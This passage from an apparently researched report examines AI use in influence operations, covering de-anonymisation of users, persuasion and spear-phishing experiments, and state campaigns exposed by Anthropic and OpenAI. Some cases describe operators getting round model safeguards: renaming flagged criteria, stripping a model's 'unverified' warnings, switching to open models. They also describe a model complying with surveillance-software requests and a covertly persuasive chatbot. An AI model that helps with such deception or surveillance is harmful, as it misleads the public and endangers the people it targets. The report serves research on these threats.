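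They used a different method to estimate how well matching would work at a larger scale. They split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, then had a model match the two parts among up to 10,000 candidates. Extrapolating to a million candidates, they estimated that the method would still find about 35% of the matches, again with 90% of its answers correct. They describe this estimate as coarse, with a large margin of error.

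Lermen and colleagues attribute the change to cost, since the models use the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice. If a government wanted to identify 10,000 anonymous critics and the Hacker News results held for them, which is optimistic, it would get about 6,700 correct names and 740 wrong ones for $10,000 to $40,000. The wrong names might not deter a government that is willing to arrest the wrong people.

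### Fitting the message to the person

An operator who knows something about a person can tailor a message to them. Experiments on political persuasion disagree about how much this helps.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate political and social questions online for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated how much they agreed with the proposition before and after the debate.

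Compared with people who faced a human opponent without their personal data, people who faced GPT-4 with the data had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent. The odds were 22% higher for GPT-4 without the data and 16% lower for human opponents with it, but neither of these differences was statistically significant.

Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data. The researchers originally reported a significant advantage (P = 0.04), but they had made a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase in the odds at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128% and P = 0.07. The experiment is therefore compatible with a large benefit from personalisation or none. It is still good evidence that GPT-4 with personal data can out-argue an ordinary person.

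*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports much larger experiments in which personalisation added only 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, an improvement of about 5%.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since the confidence interval in the debate experiment is so wide. Researchers also mean different things by personalisation, which *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests as an explanation for conflicting results. The paper distinguishes between telling people that a message is meant for them, giving them information about themselves, and matching the content to whatever drives their behaviour. Knowing someone's age and education may not help much with the last.

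The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on the message used for comparison. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), messages tailored to people's personalities or values can persuade them better than generic ones, but other large studies found that tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. If a model already argues well with everyone, there is less for personal data to improve.

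The benefit of targeting may also depend on the issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which both random and optimised messages shifted opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Only targeted messages clearly shifted opinion on an immigration policy.

Their own experiment suggests a more basic limit on mass persuasion. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom chatbot. For some participants, after four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue against their view of basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants kept the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which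 shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the first shift would move the result by about 1 percentage point and the second by about 21.

The covert chatbot had information about which side each person was on and weeks to gain their trust, but it had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to it had seen any mention of the subject. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics story to the app, but 40% still never saw a mention.

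Low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the whole covert effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is presumably weaker than a sustained argument, and the researchers measured the open conversation's effect right afterwards, before it could fade. Targeting people with weak opinions wouldn't obviously have helped, because the covert effect didn't vary with how strongly participants felt at the start.

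### Spear phishing

A phishing email tries to trick its recipient into clicking a link or giving away a password. A spear phishing email is written for a particular person. Personal details are likely to be more useful in spear phishing than in a political argument, because the sender only has to make the email look like something the recipient might expect to receive, not change their opinion.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that sent emails to 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing. Ordinary phishing emails got clicks from 12% of recipients. Emails by human experts got clicks from 54%, as did emails from an AI system that researched each recipient and wrote to them without human help. When a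 person checked and improved the system's work, the rate was 56%. The system's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the participants.

The system and the human experts got identical scores but targeted people differently. The system looked up each recipient's projects and collaborators, while the experts wrote a single email offering everyone in their group a research collaboration. Choosing a well-defined audience therefore worked as well as studying each person. But each group had only about 25 people from similar backgrounds, and Heiding and colleagues doubt that one email would work as well for a larger and more varied group.

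In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with about 7,700 recipients, as part of a university's phishing awareness training. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails that models had personalised from public information, and 24.2% for emails that people had personalised. Generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so the gain came from information about the recipient rather than the quality of the model's prose.

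The human emails did far better this time, probably in part because people wrote them for individual recipients instead of a whole group. The researchers also used models that an attacker could run privately, and made little effort to get better results from them.

Models are much cheaper per click than people. Personalising an email with a model cost about $0.03, or about $0.30 per click. To match that, a person whose emails had a 24.2% click rate would have to produce each one for about 7 cents, which allows 13 seconds of work at $20 an hour. A model therefore suits an attacker who will take any victim, but one who needs a particular executive would do better to pay a person, at least with the models in this test. Hackers do still tend to choose their main targets themselves.

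More information about a target doesn't always make phishing more effective. Czybik and colleagues got the highest click rates from recipients with a low to medium amount of public information. In *Engineered Persuasion*, an experiment that may help explain this, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each additional level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised by 28% the odds that participants said they would click. But details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to email made participants suspicious, and a model working from a longer profile has more opportunities to make such mistakes.

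Francia and colleagues measured stated intentions, not real clicks, because participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 35 AI-written emails. Readers found the better-personalised ones less suspicious (correlation −0.49).

### Mass persuasion and identified people

The experiments mostly support the claim about mass persuasion. Fitting messages to individuals improved political persuasion by about 5% in the largest experiments, but phishing emails fitted to individuals got about 2.6 times as many clicks. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is wide enough to be informative. Email also reaches the person the sender has chosen, unlike a post from a fake account. Better targeting might help operators more if they could hold long private conversations with many voters, but they would first have to get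 those voters to talk.

A stronger objection is that mass persuasion can depend on a few politicians and journalists, who lift an operation into the higher categories of the Breakout Scale by repeating its story. One operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates compiled detailed personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. Anthropic couldn't confirm that any of the files reached their intended recipients. If a model were better than a person at finding the one politician likely to repeat a false story, delegating that choice could add a great deal to a mass campaign, but none of these experiments tested whether models are better at this.

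When the targets are identified people, delegation mainly lets an operator consider far more of them. People still made or approved most of the final choices in the surveillance cases, but the models drew up the shortlists. A stranger may face questioning if a police force puts the wrong name on a list, whereas an influence operation that sends a post to the wrong voters wastes a post.

AI companies will find this delegation hard to block because much of the work looks harmless. Heiding and colleagues had to work around safeguards to get some phishing emails written, but the models never refused to research the recipients. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting attempts to unmask users, since each step resembles ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Claude refused some of the most explicit requests, including covert interrogation in the Syrian case and direct profiling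 in the Iranian one, but it complied with many of the Iranian units' requests for surveillance software. Klein told Axios that some operators switch to open models when safeguards get in their way.

The harm also depends on what the operator can do to the people on the list. A commercial firm with 39 names can message them or sell their details, while the Iranian security services can arrest those in Iran and pressure the families of those abroad. Delegated targeting is therefore most dangerous when the operator already has the power to hurt people but previously lacked the staff to find them.

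## Producing content

All nine influence operations in Anthropic's 2026 report used Claude to write or rewrite material. Writing was also the first job that operators gave to language models, partly because early chatbots could do little else. It was also less risky to delegate, since an operator can read a draft post in seconds and discard it, whereas a model that mismanages fake accounts may lose them. Human writers were also expensive, especially those who could pass for natives of another country. In an early forecast, OpenAI expected language models to make influence operations cheaper, bring in new kinds of operators, and favour propagandists-for-hire who automated their writing.

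The takedown reports probably overstate how much operators use models for writing compared with other stages, because AI companies see little of what happens after the writing.

A model can help an influence operation produce more content, write it in better language, or make arguments that change more minds. More and better-written content does not necessarily change more minds. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

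### Who decided what to say

In most of the published cases, people decided what the operation would claim and the model wrote the text. The Kenyan operator who ordered tweets fifty at a time (GTG-54004) chose the messages beforehand. One set praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and another said the opposition coalition was falling apart. Claude wrote the tweets to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. The operator used the same workflow to advertise retail brands.

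OpenAI has described three operations from China that also used its models mainly to produce content. One, which it calls "Data Center Bandwagon", produced comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators also invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States, and used ChatGPT for clerical work such as extracting usernames and formatting worksheets.

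OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) covers a second group, which ordered short comments and political cartoons attacking American trade policy. The operators specified that the cartoons show President Trump and never Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments.

The third operation, described in OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025), is older. The name refers to the line China draws on maps around most of the South China Sea and to the em dashes in the operation's posts. The operators generated posts in bulk accusing Vietnam of environmental damage, attacking the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, and discrediting Hong Kong democracy activists. They also asked for advice, including on how to start a TikTok challenge.

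The French advertising agency (GTG-54002) automated more of the work. Its prompts always specified the same format so that software could publish the results directly. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and adapted others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The agency chose the audiences and the slant, apparently based on who was paying.

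The Bangladeshi operator (GTG-54006) delegated the most to Claude. A script prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and it must have run about 100 times to produce the totals Anthropic found. The operator set the party line and wanted the news "hot and aggressive", but Claude made up the events, so the operator had delegated, within limits, the decision about what the operation would claim.

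| Operation | Material produced | Who chose the claims | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya (GTG-54004) | Batches of 50 posts | Operator | Category One |
| Tech and Tariffs | Short comments and cartoons | Mostly the operator | Category One |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Comments and images | Mostly the operator | No meaningful breakout |
| Nine-emdash Line | Posts in bulk, mainly English and Cantonese | Mostly the operator | Category Two |
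| French agency (GTG-54002) | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Operator set the slant | Category Two |
| Bangladesh (GTG-54006) | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Model, within a party line | Category Three, though arguably Two |

Six cases are too few to show whether delegating the claims makes any difference. None of the six had a confirmed breakout, so the higher ratings mostly reflect how many platforms an operation used. Among all of Anthropic's cases, the widest genuine reach came through state broadcasters, which already had audiences.

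### More text

Influence operators had plenty of text before language models became popular. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, describes six networks that Twitter had linked to China and Iran and removed before the 2022 American midterm elections. Twitter released the data a month before ChatGPT came out. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them, or 84%, got no likes. DiResta, who helped analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, concludes that the effort put into a campaign is not evidence of its impact.

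The pattern seems to have continued. In 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta thinks these accounts were partly the same network as Data Center Bandwagon. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, reconstructed some of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience. Some politicians still cited the full 200,000 as evidence that China had manufactured opposition to data centres. So an operation that persuades nobody can still do some harm by giving people an excuse to dismiss genuine critics.

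If each post has a small and roughly independent chance of taking off, ten times as many posts should produce about ten times as many hits, so volume can help even when most posts fail. Some posts do take off. The most successful tweet from the 2022 networks got 31,303 engagements, although some of these may have come from the operators' own accounts. But the chances aren't independent when an account has no followers, because all its posts fail for the same reason.

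*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best field evidence on what AI changes inside a working operation. It compares articles from a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after the site started using generative AI. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI therefore seems to have increased the site's output without making each article more effective, though a before-and-after comparison of one site can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time.

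*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network analysis firm Graphika, came to a similar view from several campaigns. It found that generative AI had made influence operations' production faster and larger in scale. Researchers had instead expected it to make the operations more sophisticated and deceptive, especially around elections.

### Better language

Clumsy phrasing used to expose foreign operations. An operator who wanted convincing English had to find people who could write it and were willing to do this kind of work. Now the operator can use a language model to write the English and choose staff for their loyalty. One French agency could publish in about 20 languages, and the Tech and Tariffs operators worked in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan.

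Some operators may now care more about quality than volume. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, examined X accounts it had classified as pro-Russian or pro-Chinese between 2024 and 2026. It concluded that Russia and China were using AI for images, translation and accounts that behaved more like people, rather than to flood the platform. This seems to conflict with Graphika's findings, but the two firms looked at different sets of accounts. Two Six also relied on a machine-learning model to decide which accounts belonged to influence operations, so its conclusions depend on that model's accuracy.

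Better language doesn't fix the other flaws that make an account look fake. The Nine-emdash Line posts were fluent, but the accounts had stock profile photos and default usernames, and often the only replies came from other accounts in the network. In one exchange, an operator posted criticism of Hong Kong activists from one account and then generated a reply praising them from another. OpenAI judged that AI had given these operators more convenience but not necessarily more capability.

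Operators also don't need a leading company's model to write acceptable posts. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested four small models that run on ordinary hardware. He gave each model eight personas, such as a sarcastic far-right commenter or an empathetic moderate, and had it respond to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. For each discussion, the model wrote one reply to the original post and one rebuttal of the comment that the original poster had found most convincing. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal.

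Another model scored how well each reply matched its persona's style, tone and political stance. Every model's typical score was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and scores varied more by persona than by model. Arguing also made the extreme personas more extreme. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of their replies to the original post counted as extreme, compared with 69% to 85% of their rebuttals.

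Olejnik concludes that automated propaganda is already within reach of small groups and even individuals. The experiment supports this for writing in character, but it didn't test whether people would find the replies persuasive or mistake them for a person's. No human scored the replies. The scoring model was a version of one of the four models that wrote them, but it gave that model the lowest marks for staying in character, so its scores weren't obviously biased towards that model. The models also followed length instructions poorly. In direct replies to the original post, at most a quarter of any model's output came within 20% of the 300 characters requested.

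Olejnik expected covert operators to avoid hosted models because the company running the model could expose them. Many used hosted models anyway, including the Iranian state propaganda institutions that Anthropic removed in 2026. More careful operators may have avoided hosted models, but takedown reports from AI companies wouldn't show that.

### More persuasive arguments

In *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues reported the largest experiments on whether models can change political opinions. In three studies, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The 707 issues were balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which ran for two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final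 opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Training after this initial stage could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made no clear difference. In a more effective method, the model produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model, trained on how earlier participants had responded, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version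 of GPT-4o. An operator can therefore get a persuasive model without using a frontier one, but needs data on what has changed people's minds.

Prompting also affected persuasion. The researchers compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with several strategies from the psychology of persuasion. The most effective strategy was to provide facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. An instruction to reframe the issue in moral terms did worse than the basic one, although appeals to people's values sound more manipulative. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

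The researchers used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to check 466,769 of those claims, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A plausible explanation is that models pushed to make more factual claims run out of accurate ones.

Inaccuracy would be a serious problem for a health ministry but a much smaller one for a covert operator. Someone tied to a Russian state media operation had Claude write up claims that Claude flagged as unverified, then told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. The main drawback for such an operator is that false claims are easier to debunk.

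The 2025 experiments compared models with each other, not with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four further experiments. Ordinary participants shifted opinion by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points, even though the debaters chose the issues, had paid time for research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

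The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement to 9.7 points wasn't statistically significant.

In the first study, the debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Much of its advantage therefore came from giving more information to someone who was willing to read it.

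In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

### From an experiment to a feed

A paid participant in a conversation reads every message, hears one side of the argument and answers questions about it immediately afterwards, whereas someone scrolling through a social media feed may skip a post, distrust the account or see someone else contradict it.

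Length is a particular problem because a standard post on X holds 280 characters, or about 50 words, which is close to the limit that removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters. Even so, an AI that matches an elite debater would be a large improvement on most troll farms. Under that limit, the AI was still about twice as persuasive as ordinary participants, and it costs far less than a world champion debater. But that result comes from conversations averaging more than six exchanges, and most posts get no reply.

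Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments also tested a single 200-word message, which is closer to a post. Conversations with the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive, which implies that the message alone shifted opinion by about 7 points. That is still a large effect, although participants had to read the message. About 40% of the conversations' effect remained a month after the first study.

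Suppose an operator wants to influence a million voters with such a message, and its effect fades at the same rate. A month later, a voter who read it would have moved by 2.8 points. If 1% of them read it, average opinion among the million would have moved by 0.028 points. Making the message twice as persuasive would double that figure, and so would getting 2% of them to read it. In the 2026 experiments, the best AI was less than three times as persuasive as an ordinary person, whereas the readership of a post can easily vary a thousandfold. An operation on public platforms can therefore gain far more by finding readers than by improving its arguments. Low exposure also limited the covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested.

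The experimental results apply better to private messages, where an operator can hold someone's attention. The exile network that impersonated an Iranian activist had such conversations. An operator could in principle have thousands of them at once, more than any troll farm could staff. Persuasiveness would then matter a great deal, but only after the operator got people to reply.

Some operations try to draw attention to a topic rather than change opinions. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a study by Clemson researchers, who tracked invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The stories came from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 and spread through social media and into Google searches. In this view, Russia mostly tries to change what people talk about, so a story that nobody believes could still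 succeed if enough people look it up.

Volume can also have effects that experiments with a single message don't measure. Many accounts repeating one opinion may make it look popular, even if no single post is convincing. In harassment, the victim may read every comment, so a low engagement rate is a poor measure of the harm. Besides their cartoons, the Tech and Tariffs operators generated comments to harass Chinese dissidents. The operation's Category One rating doesn't depend on whether any of those dissidents stopped speaking publicly.

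### What cheap content is worth

This evidence may mean that writing no longer limits these operations, so more of it adds little. Bans and refusals provide a rough test, and in two cases they didn't stop the operation. OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts behind Nine-emdash Line, but part of the network kept posting on X, where the Philippine news site Philstar found it independently. The campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi also went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. The operators may have switched to another model, though. If so, these cases show only that content is easy to replace.

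The other reading is that easily produced content makes later stages possible. The French agency produced an average of about 127 articles for each of its 70 sites. Almost nobody read them, but a hundred articles and named reporters make a site look like a local newsroom. The agency also designed the articles to improve the sites' search rankings, which might have brought in readers later. An operator who wants to find the most effective version of a message also needs many versions to compare.

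Influence campaigns may also reach people through chatbots. In October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had links to Russia, and AI tools made by Google and Microsoft repeated some of its false claims. A voter might trust a chatbot's answer more than a post from an unknown account. But this case involved only one video, so it is better evidence for the value of cheap, realistic fakes than for the value of producing content in large volumes.

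Lower writing costs also let more people run operations. One person in a rural district of Bangladesh could run a fake newsroom that would once have needed several writers. The earlier formula for expected harm omits this effect because it describes a single operator with a fixed budget. If costs fall so far that ten times as many people try, total harm could grow even if each operation does as little harm as those in the table.

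The two readings are compatible, because the value of easily produced content depends on how well an operator can distribute it. In the earlier invented example, having a model produce content added eight times as much expected harm once a model also handled distribution. Most of the published content operations lacked effective distribution. Gaining it might not require better writing, since when Anthropic banned the French agency, it already had its articles, sites and accounts and lacked only an audience.

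## Distributing content and reaching real audiences

An operator who wants readers has to obtain accounts or websites, decide when and where each one acts, and, if possible, get into channels people already follow. Accounts are cheap, and at least one operator has let a model decide what each account does. But the operations with the widest known reach relied on a radio station, news outlets and unwitting employees, and people did most of what was needed to get access to them.

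According to LAist, Nimmo, who by then investigated influence operations for OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI gave operators more volume and better translations but didn't help with distribution, their main challenge. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed rated above Category Two.

### What an account costs

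The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers presented in *Science* in 2025, tracks what sellers charge to get a new fake account past a platform's phone check. The average price was about $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and harder to get anonymously.

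Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok accounts cost roughly ten cents each, while WhatsApp and Telegram accounts cost closer to a dollar. Messaging apps can reveal which country a phone number comes from, so an operator posing as a local needs a local number there, but can claim to be from anywhere on Facebook or X.

At the American price, the French advertising agency's 320 or so X accounts would have cost about $83, and the Malaysian platform's 1,000 accounts about $260. Even at the Japanese price, 1,000 accounts would cost less than $5,000. Registering accounts is therefore hardly a barrier, and a model that did it for free would save an operator very little money.

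These prices leave out the cost of keeping accounts from being removed, and a new account has no followers, without which it may be worth little. Stop News, a Russian operation that posted videos with an AI newsreader, had 172 followers on its main X account for Africa, and none of that account's posts appeared to have more than four retweets (OpenAI, 2025). Its videos did better, with between 87 and 63,300 views each on a TikTok channel that had only about 1,900 followers. On YouTube, 50 videos averaged about 5,100 views each, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them.

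### Deciding what each account does

An account without followers can still reach people by replying to someone who has followers, because those followers may see the reply. Who sees the account then depends largely on which posts it replies to.

The commercial operation with more than 100 accounts, which Anthropic reported in spring 2025, let Claude decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, based on the persona's political views and what the client wanted. Claude also wrote prompts for image generators and judged the resulting images. The operator sold this service to clients in several countries outside the United States and kept a separate set of political messages for each client.

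Delegation let the operator make many small decisions that a person would have had little time for. If each of 100 accounts considers 200 posts a day, that makes 20,000 daily decisions about which posts to ignore. At ten seconds each, these would take a person about 56 hours, so the operator would need seven full-time employees to make them.

Anthropic says the operation engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. This could mean that many real users responded, or only that the fake accounts liked and commented on many real users' posts. In the second case, the figure measures how active the operation was, not how many people it influenced. The accounts promoted moderate political views, and no post went viral, but the operator was aiming to keep people engaged over a long period instead.

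Anthropic didn't establish whether the operation changed anyone's mind or who paid for it, though its messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns. Anthropic also didn't rate the operation on Nimmo's Breakout Scale, but by his definitions it would be at least Category Two because it used two platforms.

We also don't know whether Claude chose well. A script that liked every post containing certain words might have done as well, and so might an employee making little effort. In the earlier worked example, distribution adds more risk than content only if the model raises the chance of success from 2% to more than 3%. The 2025 case shows that an operator can delegate these choices for a hundred accounts at once, but it doesn't show that the model raises the chance of success that much.

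### Broadcasters

Other operators used channels that already had an audience. The clearest example is the Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-04001. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to write material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. According to All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017.

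The operator supplied the pro-Russian and anti-French topics and talking points, and seems to have done most of the planning before opening Claude. Claude turned the points into scripts, posts and graphics that looked like the work of local journalists. It also wrote a system for scoring staff and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". When Claude flagged the scoring as politically weighted, the operator kept the criteria but gave them neutral names.

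People handled the distribution. The operators got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on SputnikPro, a Russian state programme that trains foreign journalists. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material every day, Telegram channels amplified it and local news outlets carried it.

Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media (GTG-24015). One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the state news agency RIA Novosti, and other outlets repeated them, so a single claim seemed to have several independent sources. This user also spread invented, defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary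 election of September 2025. A contractor wrote articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik, and an employee of a state outlet had Claude prepare on-screen captions and voiceover scripts.

Claude made each of these people more productive, but the outlets already had editors and audiences. The outlets' reach varied widely. Anthropic matched some of Claude's text to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, and other text to a script that aired. It couldn't tell how much of the outlets' output came from Claude, and it didn't give the operation a Breakout rating.

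### Borrowed credibility

An operation (GTG-84002) that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates tried to reach officials and diplomats through people and organisations they might trust. It aimed to damage the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and to protect the Emirates from criticism over the war in Sudan. It paid for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts and set up a front organisation, which copied the identity of a real Swiss one, to publish human rights reports.

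The operator also used Claude to ghost-write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the Emirates. The material used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation to make it seem to come from independent witnesses. If the two people gave the speeches, their essential contribution was being able to get a turn to speak, which generated text could not replace.

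Anthropic's report is inconsistent about whether the ghost-written testimony was delivered. Its list of trends mentions testimony delivered in a live session, but in the account of the case, Anthropic says it couldn't confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because it was active on several platforms, and said a higher rating would require evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

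The International Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel, with members including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI found that users in Russia were promoting it with ChatGPT. The institute published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia and filled most of the rest of its website with other people's work. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

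ChatGPT wrote few, if any, of these articles. The operators mainly used it to write social media posts that linked to the site, and replies asking real users of the newsletter platform Substack to follow the institute. The posts typically got few views. The operators also had a dozen Telegram channels about politics in Germany, the United States and elsewhere, most of them with 10,000 to 20,000 followers. They used ChatGPT to design the channels' logos and to write posts for at least one channel. OpenAI doesn't explain how the channels gained their followers. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three, citing some signs that it had reached real audiences.

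### Dark Clark

In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation and an Iranian one. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines, respectively. OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five and Bogus Bylines Category Four, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks are rated above Category One or Two.

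Dark Clark aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators ran the Social Research Center, supposedly a think tank on relations between India and Latin America. Its leader, "Mia Clark", was an AI-generated persona. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the staff, who were real people, apparently did not know they were working for Russians and did their research in good faith. Their original work made up much of what the centre published.

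The operators used ChatGPT to help make fake leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia, an employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government publicly denied the claim.

But they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and only in small part to generate fakes, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). One report described a hoax in which they posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, and a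 Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring professed supporters of Bandera from entering the country.

According to NPR, this response made Dark Clark the widest-reaching influence operation OpenAI had come across. The hoax depended on schools believing a letter or call from an official body, and then journalists in two countries finding the result newsworthy. Nobody has reported that a model chose the schools or planned the hoax.

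Some caution about the rating is sensible because the operators described the hoax in their own reports, and OpenAI found that they sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. The Peruvian article confirms that a school held an event, but not that Russians were behind it. The fact-checks and official denials elsewhere in Latin America are stronger evidence that the operation's fakes spread.

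### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and pitched their articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, to small and medium-sized outlets. ChatGPT polished the articles and helped write the pitches. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, an average of six or seven a month. OpenAI thought the work looked like that of a commercial firm but couldn't identify which one.

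The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. These got few likes, views or replies, whereas one outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators and the model were the same in both cases, which suggests that the channel explains the difference. However, the articles were also longer, and the operators may have put more work into them.

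Placement in a large outlet doesn't guarantee readers, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Some placements were also easier to get than they look. One of the fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and post without prior staff review. The Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, is a better example of a real placement. NPR cites NBC News's finding that the Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors.

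Good writing seems to have helped here more than on social media, because an editor can reject a submission for being clumsy. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that AI had given the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled a few years earlier.

### Comparing the ratings

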